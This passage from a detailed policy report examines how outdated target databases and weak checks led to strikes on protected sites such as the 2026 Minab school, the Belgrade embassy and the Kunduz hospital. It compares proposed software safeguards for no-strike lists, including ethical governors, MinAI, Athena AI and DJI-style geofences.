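| Bloomberg, October | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The number 168 appears once as the count of children killed and once as the count of everyone killed, so somebody may have confused the two. The other sources that count children separately give figures of 120 to 123.

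President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. By March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the full investigation in April. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the intelligence on a strike. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, while an American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon leaders wanted to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A provision in the House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within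 30 days of completing it.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission cited the failure to take feasible precautions to verify that the target was military. Its finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Iran has since begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

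Al Jazeera's March analysis concluded that the targeting was probably deliberate. The later reporting supports this only in the sense that the planners probably did aim at that building, but they believed it was military.

### The dispute over the cause

Much of the argument concerns the Maven Smart System, planning software that Palantir supplies to the American military. It combines satellite images, surveillance and intelligence reports, and staff can also use it to plan strikes. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for the system.

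Published accounts differ on what Maven did before the war. The Washington Post reported that it suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that it helped planners choose weapons. However, officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets and only helps intelligence officers find points of interest. A former senior defence official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that two intelligence agencies also build their target databases in Maven. A target that "came from Maven" may therefore be one a person identified years earlier. Another former official told the Post that it would be surprising if the Minab site hadn't already been on a list.

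Some officials and commentators attribute the strike to ordinary human error. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, suggests that planners gave the whole naval compound one identification number, placed an aimpoint on the building that later became the school, and kept that aimpoint in a contingency plan for years. This is a guess, but it would explain why the aimpoint remained after the military stopped using the building.

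Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible but untested. A school that is easy to find once somebody knows to look for it is much harder to find when it is one of several thousand entries.

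Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon investigation describes a larger role for software. Investigators found that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that others were responsible for the data and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

Both accounts could be true. The software may have worked as designed while its users relied on a check that it did not perform. Responsibility then depends on what Palantir and the Pentagon had told those users, which the published accounts do not establish. If a manual or training course had made clear that Maven did not check the age of its data, most of the blame would fall on the users and their commanders. If old records looked the same as recent ones on the display, the designers would share the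 blame.

Others blame speed. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate each step. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that before the Iran campaign, staff could do work on target lists in minutes that used to take hours. Staff had a matter of days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets after negotiations with Iran collapsed.

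The bypassed warnings are strong evidence that haste mattered. Somebody knew the records were old and went ahead because updating them would take too long. But haste can't explain the years before 2026, when staff reviewed the building several times without a war to prepare for and still didn't change the label. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to reexamine the building.

Adding more reviewers would not necessarily have helped either. According to The New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all handled the target, and confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. If five reviewers work independently and each has an even chance of catching a wrong label, about 3% of wrong labels get past all five. If all five read the same database entry, the share is close to 50%, because the later reviewers add almost nothing.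 No one from the civilian-protection team, which the Pentagon had cut heavily, reviewed the site.

On present evidence, the wrong record made the strike possible, and the decision to approve old targets without rechecking them removed the best remaining chance to stop it. Maven's contribution is less certain. It probably made an opening assault of that size easier to prepare, and some people trusted it to do a job it didn't do, but the building had been mislabelled since about 2016 or earlier.

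### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

American forces had made a similar mistake 27 years earlier. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had nominated the building as a target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

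George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the error to a congressional committee that summer. The agency's officers had the correct street address for the arms headquarters but no reliable map position. They estimated one from the house numbers on nearby parallel streets, a method too crude for aiming a bomb, and the position they got was the embassy's. None of the databases the military used to check targets had the embassy in the right place, because it had moved to a new building a few years before. A check for protected sites near the aimpoint therefore found no embassy. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms headquarters and raised this concern before the attack, but the attack went ahead.

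Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Tenet told the committee that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin", according to The New York Times's report on Minab.

The Belgrade planners intended to strike a real arms agency, but their coordinates belonged to another building, the embassy. Better address-matching could have prevented that mistake. It would not have protected the school in Minab, because the planners there hit the building they intended, which was no longer military.

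In each case, the databases did not show the protected building as it was on the day of the strike, so checks against them did not flag it. One person each time had doubts, but those doubts never led to a formal block on the target. Later reviewers assumed that somebody else had established the basic facts. Tenet's complaint about overstretched staff would also have applied to Central Command in 2026. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

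### How quickly records go out of date

A small annual rate of change produces a large backlog. Suppose a database holds 10,000 sites, all correct at the start, and 1% of sites change use each year. If nobody updates the records and no site changes back, the number of wrong records after *t* years is

10,000 × (1 − 0.99^*t*).

After seven years, about 680 records are wrong. The total is slightly below 700 because some sites change more than once, but each wrong record is counted only once.

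Not all of these errors are dangerous. A barracks may have become a warehouse, or one kind of shop may have replaced another. If one change in ten turned a military site into a protected one, about 68 of the 10,000 records would list a protected place as military, and an opening assault on 1,000 sites drawn at random from the database would include about seven of them. The real rates for Iran are unknown and would vary a great deal between places. War also speeds up change as people flee, hospitals relocate and families shelter in whatever buildings are still standing.

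Regular checking reduces the backlog but takes analysts' time. The next table assumes that analysts spread their checks evenly over the year and correct every error they find.

| Each record checked every | Checks a year | Wrong records at any time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years | About 1,430 | About 340 |
| Three years | About 3,330 | About 150 |
| One year | 10,000 | About 50 |

Checking every site in one modest database once a year would mean checking about 40 sites every working day. Armed forces have tended to do these checks in bursts instead. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets, and the critical ones took more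 than a year, the Los Angeles Times reports.

A burst of that kind needs more warning than a government usually gives before starting a war. It also tends to focus on the most threatening targets. This is reasonable if the aim is to destroy missiles before they can be fired, but it leaves quiet sites until last, and a former base that is now a school is likely to be one of them.

### Linking the databases and replacing MIDB

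The most obvious remedy is to connect the database that planners read to the tools that analysts write in. At least two systems for recording remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the authoritative database. In a targeting document that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and Bloomberg has seen, the military concedes that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" and discourages reliance on local databases.

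A link would have put the 2019 remark where a planner could find it, but the planner might not have acted on it. If the remark had appeared as one more line of free text in a long record, someone preparing 1,000 targets in a few days could easily have missed it. A stronger version would turn any such remark into a formal dispute that blocks approval until a named person resolves it. Careless or mistaken remarks could then hold up lawful attacks, so this version would need staff to settle the disputes.

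The American senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary in July and asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what review must follow. He noted that the school had continued to be revalidated after the analyst raised concerns. A software link might have been enough if the later reviewers never saw the analyst's remark. But if they saw it and confirmed the target anyway, the fault lay in the review, and better software connections would not have helped.

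The Pentagon is replacing MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), will automate more of the work but is years behind schedule. MIDB remains the authoritative source in the meantime.

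MARS should reduce the work of updating records, which matters because much of the backlog comes from a shortage of analysts' time. But it might not have prevented the strike on the school, because both MARS and MIDB carried warnings that the Iranian records were stale, and the commanders set those warnings aside. While both systems are in use, an analyst may also correct a record in one and leave the old version in the other.

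### Comparing records with public maps and new pictures

Software could also look for evidence that contradicts a record. The simplest check would search public maps, business directories and websites for a school, clinic or other civilian site at the coordinates of every proposed target. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check would have had a good chance of finding the school at Minab, which had a website and, according to Reuters, appeared in Iranian business listings.

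The main weakness of public sources is incomplete coverage. A village clinic or a school for displaced children may have no online presence, so an empty search result is weak evidence about whether a place is civilian. Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. The safest rule is to let public information pause an attack for review, but never to treat its absence as evidence that a target is military. A false label would then delay the attacker, and an analyst with a recent image could often recognize it as false.

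Automatic change detection instead compares two images of the same place, allows for differences in angle, shadow and season, and marks what has been built, removed or altered. American forces already have such tools. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally look over targets in the last day or two before a strike and send any that seem odd for a detailed comparison by computer. The computer therefore checks only sites that someone already finds suspicious. It would be better for a program to compare every site on the list and send people the ones that have changed.

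The changes that an image comparison can show depend on the date of the older image. At Minab, comparing images from 2019 and December 2025 might have shown little beyond the clinic's new walls, since the school building was already a school in 2019. A comparison with the 2013 image would have shown the dividing wall, the new entrances and the play area. The older image should therefore date from when someone last confirmed what the building was for, so the database has to store that date.

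Even a good detector would leave plenty of work. If the program flagged 90% of the sites that had changed use and 5% of those that hadn't, then after seven years without updates it would correctly flag about 610 of the 10,000 sites, wrongly flag about 470 and miss about 70. A strike list of 1,000 sites drawn from them would produce about 108 flags. If each took an analyst two hours to resolve, 27 analysts could clear them in an eight-hour day. A large headquarters could manage that if it were willing to spare the day. Most of the missed sites would be ones that looked much the same from outside despite their new use, such as an office block that now houses a clinic.

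The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven along these lines. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing targets before a strike. A person familiar with the new tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how reliable the tools are without the number of errors they missed.

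Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases by itself. This limit is sensible, because a program that could rewrite records could also mislabel a school as a barracks in every system at once. But it means a person must enter each correction in MIDB. If nobody does, the error can reappear in the next plan that uses the old record, or in an ally's copy.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date would make a target record unusable after a set period unless someone confirmed it again. The warnings that the Iranian records needed checking were a weak form of this, because commanders were still free to proceed without checking, and under pressure they did. In a stronger form, the software would block an expired target from a strike list until an analyst had attached a recent image and confirmed the building's function.

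Militaries may object that this could remove many lawful targets just when a commander needs them most. Much of the Iranian data was more than ten years old, so a strict two-year limit would have removed a large part of the opening list. Commanders would probably insist on an override for urgent cases, such as an air-defence site that threatens incoming aircraft. The override need not cover a supposed naval building that has stood in the same place for a decade, because it will usually still be there the next day, after someone has checked it.

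Staff could also defeat the system by renewing dates without checking the records. The repeated revalidation of the Minab site suggests that this is a real danger. A new date on an unexamined record is worse than an old one because it gives later readers false confidence. Requiring a new picture and the name of the person who examined it would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it.

An out-of-date target entry should stop being usable, but an out-of-date no-strike entry should stay in force and be queued for checking. Otherwise, a hospital would lose its protection if an analyst was too busy to review its entry. This rule would keep some abandoned clinics off limits for longer than necessary, and a commander who wanted to attack one would first have to send someone to confirm that it was empty.

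## Building the restriction into the system

Even an accurate no-strike list cannot protect a hospital if nobody checks it before an attack. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) points out that hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen were on no-strike lists when American and Saudi-led forces hit them. Most of the attacks in Yemen were planned at short notice, as was the 2015 American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, which left staff little time to check lists. Engineers have therefore proposed building the check into the machine, so that it runs even if staff forget it.

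The table compares four such designs with the geofence that the Chinese manufacturer DJI once used to keep its customers' drones away from airports and prisons.

| Design | What it takes in | When it runs | What it can block | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | A proposed attack, evidence about the scene, coded rules | Before the weapon's release | Attacks that a rule forbids, that no rule requires, or that would do too much collateral damage | An operator, by switching off a rule |
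| MinAI | An ordered target, the weapon's own sensor data, stored locations | Until impact | Attacks on protected things that planners did not expect | Planners, by marking the thing as expected |
| Coded safety switch | A coded summary of each sighting | Before and after launch | Forbidden attacks, and attacks based on faulty or conflicting readings | Nobody, for a forbidden attack, as far as the proposal goes |
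| Athena AI | Video and other imagery | While an operator considers a target | Nothing; it alerts the operator | The operator |
| DJI's former geofence | The drone's satellite position, a list of zones | Before take-off and in flight | Take-off inside a zone and flight into it | DJI, on application |

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the best-known attempt to build such restrictions into a robot. In 2009 his laboratory, with funding from the US Army, produced a prototype "ethical governor", a module between the software that proposes a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits.

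Each rule in the governor specifies whether it forbids or requires an attack, which law or order it comes from, whether it is switched on, and when it applies. For example, the rule protecting cultural sites applies when the robot has identified a target with enough certainty and the target is near a cultural landmark. The governor stores rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory and rules from the law of war in long-term memory, where changing them requires two keys.

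A proposed attack goes through these steps:

1. The governor turns sensor readings, map data and outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks that the sensors have identified the target with more certainty than a threshold that planners set before the mission.
3. It checks every active prohibition and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
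4. It looks for at least one active rule that requires the attack, and blocks the attack if there is none.
5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that breaks no prohibition and keeps collateral damage within a limit. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

In logical form, the governor permits an attack only if

D and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₘ) and C,

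where D means that the identification is certain enough, each F is a prohibition, each O is an obligation to attack, and C means that an acceptable weapon and release position exist. An attack that is merely lawful fails this test, because some order must also require it. When the governor blocks an attack, the robot resumes its mission and the planning software receives the reason.

Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone that attacked every enemy it identified unless the governor intervened. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release positions from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged either building, and chose one that spared both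 but might have killed the people in the taxi.

The limit on collateral damage came from a table of invented values, which allowed low collateral damage for a target of importance 2 out of 5 and high collateral damage for a target of importance 5. The bomb data were also invented. They gave a radius of 500 feet for structural damage and 2,000 feet for harm to non-combatants, so a hospital between those two distances from the impact could pass the damage test even though its patients were close enough to be harmed. The governor would then include the patients in its casualty estimate, which the target's importance could outweigh, instead of treating them as off limits.

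Both scenarios gave the governor correct information, and Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification of targets was a major assumption of the research. The simulations therefore show that the logic works on good data, which is useful, but identifying targets accurately is a harder problem.

The prototype's governor would also probably treat a missing hospital record as proof that there is no hospital, a gap that matters for no-strike lists. It used ordinary propositional logic, in which a statement is either true or false. If no record places a hospital near the target, the statement "the target is near a medical facility" never appears, and the prohibition presumably counts as not breached.

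Each rule includes a written explanation, so that people can see why the governor allowed or blocked something. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion prototype, a "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission. Arkin also wanted a message to go to military lawyers for review after the action, to discourage illegal attacks. He did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the architecture, and told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback after handing in the project.

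### MinAI and MaxAI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that a design like Arkin's requires a machine to judge too much. They call it "maximally just" AI, or MaxAI, because it is meant to assess everything that is ethically permissible or required, including proportionality. They prefer "minimally just" AI, or MinAI, which encodes only what is forbidden.

In Galliott and Scholz's design, people choose the target and send it to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, it scans for protected symbols and places, signs of surrender and people who are out of the fight. If it detects any of these that the planners did not expect, it abandons the order and follows a fail-safe instruction. They also suggest programming the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites into weapons, which would be the most direct way to turn a no-strike list into a constraint.

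They give several reasons for keeping the design this small. A short set of fixed rules needs less interpretation and leaves fewer conflicts for the software to resolve. It also needs less computing power, which matters for a small, expendable weapon that may lose contact with its base. Engineers could start building it now, whereas a machine that reasons reliably about the whole law of war might never be built. Their doubts about the pace of AI have become much less convincing since 2018, but the argument from simplicity doesn't depend on them. However capable the software is, a rule against hitting a listed hospital is easier to inspect and test than a calculation of military necessity.

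Like a simple block, Arkin's governor cannot start an attack. It only blocks or modifies what other software proposes. But it must also score collateral damage and pick a weapon, and an error in either calculation could cause harm that a simple block could not.

The word "unexpected" also limits what MinAI protects. Galliott and Scholz include it mainly to deal with an enemy who paints a red cross on an ammunition store. If the planners already know about the false emblem, they can tell the weapon to ignore it. But this returns the decision to the planners, who rely on their database. If an analyst has wrongly recorded that fighters have taken over a hospital, the planners will expect to see a hospital, and the weapon will attack it despite recognising it.

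At Minab, the planners did not expect a school, so MinAI would have permitted an abort. But the school was missing from the list, and there is no report of a protective emblem on its roof. The weapon would have had to recognise a school from its appearance, which is much harder than finding a red cross.

No published test shows a MinAI weapon calling off an attack. Devitt and colleagues illustrate the recognition step with software that marks red crosses on tents and lorries in video, and with trials of software that detects raised hands and white flags. Building MinAI into a weapon would require a new legal review under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

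### Can withholding force do harm?

The main argument for MinAI is that a machine that can only withhold force cannot make things worse. Devitt and colleagues call it a safety net, because it may still catch the mistake when an operator misses a hospital and changes nothing when the operator has noticed it. If an analysis they cite is right, there are many such mistakes to catch. It covered more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and found that human error caused the vast majority. People either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters.

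Their scheme lets either the person or the machine stop an attack, so a protected entity is hit only when both fail to recognise it. Suppose operators miss 10% of protected sites and the machine misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 2%. This improvement depends on the operators staying as careful as before. If they came to rely on the machine and missed 50% of sites, the combined rate would be 10%, the same as for careful operators working without the machine. A smaller decline in care would still remove part of the benefit. Pentagon investigators looking into the Minab strike found this kind of over-reliance on Maven.

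A person and a machine may also make the same error. Smoke, darkness or a missing emblem can prevent both a person and a camera from identifying a target correctly. If both rely on the same out-of-date list, the machine adds no protection against the list's errors.

Article 36's warning that such a safeguard could lead to more attacks is more serious. A little arithmetic shows how small an increase would cancel the benefit. Let *r* be the share of civilian harm that falls on things the veto can look for, *m* its miss rate, and *k* the number of attacks compared with before. If the extra attacks are as dangerous as the old ones, total harm changes by a factor of

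*k* × [1 − *r* × (1 − *m*)].

Suppose the things the veto looks for account for 10% of the harm, and it misses 20% of them. The factor is then 0.92*k*, so about 9% more attacks would cancel the benefit. If those things accounted for half of the harm, cancelling the benefit would take about 67% more attacks. For a veto that recognises only emblems and listed sites, 10% is probably the more realistic share, because most civilians wear no emblem and live in ordinary houses.

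In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt agree that it is reasonable to worry that overconfidence in autonomous weapons might draw fighting into cities. They reply that democratic armed forces test new weapons thoroughly before adopting them. Testing can measure how often a veto fails, but it can't be used to predict where commanders will send the weapon years later. Nobody has reported using such a veto in combat, so there is no field evidence either way.

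Withholding force can also lead directly to deaths. If the software mistakes a rocket launcher for an ambulance, the launcher may go on to fire at a town. Devitt and colleagues correctly count this kind of error as a failure to achieve a military objective, but that description leaves out the deaths it can cause. They expect such errors to be rare without deliberate deception, and they propose new legal restrictions on that deception.

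The claim that the veto is harmless is therefore mostly right for an attack that somebody has already ordered, but much weaker for a whole campaign. A headquarters could measure the wider effect by comparing the number and location of attacks before and after it installed the veto.

### The coded safety switch

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objected to Arkin's governor for nearly the opposite reason. He thought a module that blocks attacks after other software has generated them would be a bottleneck, and might stop so many lawful attacks that armed forces would refuse to use it. He proposed instead a switch that keeps the weapon locked until the target's characteristics unlock it.

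Each time the weapon senses a target, it generates a "codified key", a record that includes the time, the target's apparent identity, whether it is a combatant, the sensor readings behind these judgements and the keys of other targets nearby. The key then triggers one of fourteen rules. One forbids attacks that break the law of war or the rules of engagement. Another invites a human operator to carry out an attack that isn't forbidden. If a key triggers two rules at once, the command module cancels any action it has not yet carried out and waits for a new key.

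Some of the rules deal well with problems that Arkin's prototype left open. The weapon doesn't attack if it detects a fault in the key, and a missile already in flight can abort on new evidence. In Musandu's example, what looked like a man planting a roadside bomb turns out to be a toddler playing marbles.

Other rules do more than restrain the weapon. Under the "Gotcha" rule, a weapon that learns by observation that a target is hostile starts an attack by itself. This is hard to reconcile with Musandu's statement that unsupervised learning should only constrain or inspect lethal action. It also means the proposal as a whole lacks MinAI's main advantage. Musandu wrote no code for the switch and reported no tests, so nobody knows how often its rules would clash or whether the sensors could fill in the segments reliably.

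### Athena AI

Athena AI, an Australian tool, came closer to practical use than any of these. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an image classifier that identifies non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts an operator that a person or object must not be targeted. It also displays its confidence in each label and the probability of blast damage. The operator still decides, so a careless or hurried operator can ignore an alert.

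The project drew on MinAI from its start in 2018. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions, and lawyers, philosophers and engineers then worked out how software should handle them. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of changes in the law and the performance of the neural networks. The regular review is a strength because fixed rules would gradually become outdated as the law and the networks changed.

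Roberson and colleagues describe how the team worked but give no error rates. Stephen Bornstein, a co-author, founded the company, and most of his co-authors came from the research centre that helped design the system. They announced plans for independent testing by Australia's defence science agency. By 2023, the company's product sheet listed reviews by that agency and Deakin University but gave no results (Athena AI, 2023).

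The same sheet presents the product as a way to "speed up sensor to effector links", meaning to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Its list of benefits puts faster targeting first and better compliance with the law of armed conflict second. The two may be compatible, because an operator with less to do has more attention left to notice a red cross. But a customer who buys the tool for speed may also use it to attack more targets, in which case the argument that it can only reduce harm no longer applies.

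The American video-processing firm SightLine Applications (2025) announced in March 2025 that it had bought Athena AI. According to Business News Australia's *SightLine Applications in strategic US defence play by acquiring Brisbane's Athena AI*, SightLine planned to build Athena's software into its own image-processing platform, and its products had more than 50,000 installations and licences. The article lists counter-drone work, surveillance and fire control among Athena's uses. It mentions "integrated rules of engagement considerations" but not protected symbols, so it is unclear how prominent the original safeguard remains.

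The company's status in 2026 is hard to establish. Stoago's *What does ATHENA ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE PTY LTD do for the Australian Government?* lists Australian defence contracts with the company, the largest worth $4.1 million. One has the reference CRN01/2026, which suggests that the defence department was still a customer in 2026. There seems to be no public evidence that Athena has prevented a mistaken attack, or that anyone has turned its alerts into a hard block.

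### Hard block or warning

A hard block stops the action, while a warning lets the user continue. Armed forces have not published figures that compare the two, but an invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose 1,000 proposed targets include 10 protected sites, and the software recognises 9 of them but also wrongly flags 20 lawful targets. The table is based on the assumption that operators override 30% of correct warnings and 90% of false ones.

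| Result | Hard block | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Protected sites attacked | 1 | About 4 |
| Lawful attacks lost | 20 | 2 |

With a warning instead of a block, 18 more lawful attacks go ahead, but so do about three more attacks on protected sites. Operators under pressure would probably override more of the correct flags, which strengthens the case for a block. If the list were full of old and mistaken entries, there would be more false flags, and commanders would push for a warning.

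DJI has tried both approaches with civilian drones. It introduced no-fly zones in 2013 and expanded them over the next few years. The drone found its position by satellite and compared it with a list of zones. According to DroneLife (2016), DJI called the system "advisory only", yet it prevented flight in the most restricted zones, such as Washington, D.C.

Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* explains how DJI's flight blocks worked. A drone could not take off inside a restricted zone. If it reached the edge of one in flight, it slowed down and hovered. If it got inside, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it only sideways on the way down. Users with a legitimate reason could sometimes apply to DJI to unlock a zone.

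In January 2024 DJI began replacing the blocks in Britain and parts of the European Union with warnings that pilots can dismiss, and it did the same in the United States a year later. DJI (2025) said it made the change partly because aviation authorities now publish their own maps of restricted areas, and because drones broadcast a Remote ID, a kind of electronic number plate, which helps the police to find offenders. It also said that the operator should bear final responsibility. The American aviation regulator confirmed to Hunterbrook that it doesn't require manufacturers to install geofencing.

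The quality of the list seems to have mattered too. DroneDJ (2025) reports that DJI drew its old zones from an international standard that didn't always match local rules. A hard block based on such a list will sometimes stop lawful flights, and the user can only get it lifted by asking the manufacturer.

Only some of these reasons carry over to weapons. Armed forces also want a named person to be responsible, and they have lists that don't match reality. But DJI could give up prevention partly because it expected the authorities to catch offenders afterwards, and punishing a commander afterwards does nothing for the patients. Enforcement has limits even for drones. A DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles in January 2025, and Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted* reports that the drone may not have been transmitting a Remote ID.

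Regulators may bring back software that blocks drones from entering no-fly zones. The European Commission (2026) published a drone security plan in February, and officials quoted by the news site Space War want member states to map these zones better so that software can eventually enforce them.

A weapon could also combine the two approaches by blocking an attack on a listed hospital until a commander with the authority to lift its protection enters an approval. This would match the American procedure for planned strikes. Troops under fire from the building could not wait for an approval, so the weapon would need an emergency override. The override should probably record who used it and why, so that reviewers can see whether its use has become routine.

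### Before launch or until impact

A check before launch is the easiest to build. Staff can run it on a large computer with the full database and investigate anything odd. But it can't detect later changes. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge just as a passenger train crossed it. The train's arrival would not have changed the bridge's entry in a database.

A check that continues until impact can respond to such changes if the weapon has enough time to turn away. Suppose a missile flies at 250 metres a second and can recognise the emblem on a hospital from 1,500 metres, which leaves six seconds before impact. If the software takes two seconds to decide and the missile can then accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, it will land about 160 metres from its original aimpoint. If smoke cuts the recognition distance to 750 metres, only one second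 remains for steering, so the missile shifts by about 10 metres and still hits the hospital.

An aborted missile must still come down somewhere. Galliott and Scholz do not specify the fail-safe instruction, but in a city the nearest open space could be a playground or a market. Planners would need to choose a safe place in advance and check it against the no-strike list. This is less of a problem for a loitering weapon, which can often fly on without attacking.

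A sensible design would therefore check the full list before launch, check it again at the last point before impact when the weapon can still respond, and use the sensor for anything that has moved in the meantime. Arkin's governor repeats its evaluation whenever the robot proposes an attack, but not after the weapon is released, so it would need a second check inside the bomb or missile.

### A stored list or one sent by radio

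A list stored on board still works when the enemy jams the signal or the weapon flies out of radio range, but it starts to go out of date as soon as technicians load it. If a command adds 12 shelters a day to its list and technicians load a copy onto a missile five days before launch, that copy will lack 60 shelters at launch. The weapon can receive a newer list by radio, but only while the link works.

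Civilian drones have had this problem. The collision over Los Angeles happened inside a temporary no-fly zone, four days before DJI's change in the United States took effect. Hunterbrook cites the drone news site DroneXL, which says a drone must connect to the internet before flight to receive newly created zones. It isn't certain that a missing update caused this collision, but a hard block with an old list would not have kept the drone out of a new zone.

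The two methods can be combined by having the weapon carry the full list and receive changes by radio during the flight. As in the American procedure, adding a site should be easier than removing one, so the weapon could accept additions readily but reject in-flight deletions that lack a senior commander's electronic signature. Additions would need authentication too, or an enemy could send false messages listing its barracks as hospitals.

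Tampering on the ground is also a risk. Devitt and colleagues recommend protecting the recognition software's training data from interference and delivering the data with the system, so that others can rebuild it. The stored list deserves at least the same care, because deleting one line could remove a hospital's protection without any change to the software.

### When the list cannot be read

A damaged file, a wrong format or a dead radio link may leave the weapon with no usable list. Engineers have to choose whether the weapon then "fails open", attacking as if nothing nearby were protected, or "fails closed", and does not attack.

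A system can fail open by accident. If a program searches an empty file for hospitals within 500 metres, it finds none, just as it would if the file were complete and no hospitals were nearby. The gap in the governor's logic would have this effect. Engineers can close it by adding a condition for any attack, for example that the list has loaded completely, covers the search area and is no older than a set limit. An unreadable list would then block the attack.

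Musandu's switch fails closed when it detects a fault in its sensors, hardware or software. Galliott and colleagues similarly recommend that a weapon shut itself down when it detects a known fault or damage. Both rules work only if the weapon detects the fault. A list that loads normally but lacks the last month's entries would raise no alarm unless the software also checked the list's date.

Commanders can fairly object to failing closed, because an enemy who learned that jamming the update link disabled every weapon in the area would jam it constantly. A stored copy of the list reduces this problem by letting the weapon keep working for a limited time after its last update, perhaps a few hours in a city that people are fleeing and several days over open sea. Failing closed is also more suitable for weapons that search for targets than for those that defend a ship against incoming missiles,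 where a failure to fire could kill the crew and the risk to a listed building is usually small.

Decision-support software needs the same safeguard on its display. If the no-strike layer fails to load, the officer sees a map with no hospitals on it, as if the area had none. The program should cover the affected area with a marking and not record the check as complete until the layer has loaded.

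## Matching a location to the list

A hospital can be on a complete and current no-strike list and still be attacked if nobody compares the list with the place where the weapon is aimed. This happened on 3 October 2015 in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, when an American gunship destroyed a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). American staff had put the hospital on their no-strike list almost a year earlier, with the correct coordinates. The fullest account is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), which is partly redacted and was written by a team under three generals brought in from outside Afghanistan.

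### The attack on the Kunduz hospital

MSF's hospital in Kunduz was added to Central Command's no-strike database on 28 October 2014. Eleven months later the Taliban captured the city, and American special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in. On 29 September 2015, MSF e-mailed the hospital's coordinates to the Pentagon, the US Army in Kabul and the Afghan government, and both American recipients confirmed that they had passed the coordinates on (MSF, 2015). The investigators found that at least 35 people in the American and NATO commands had received the location before the attack.

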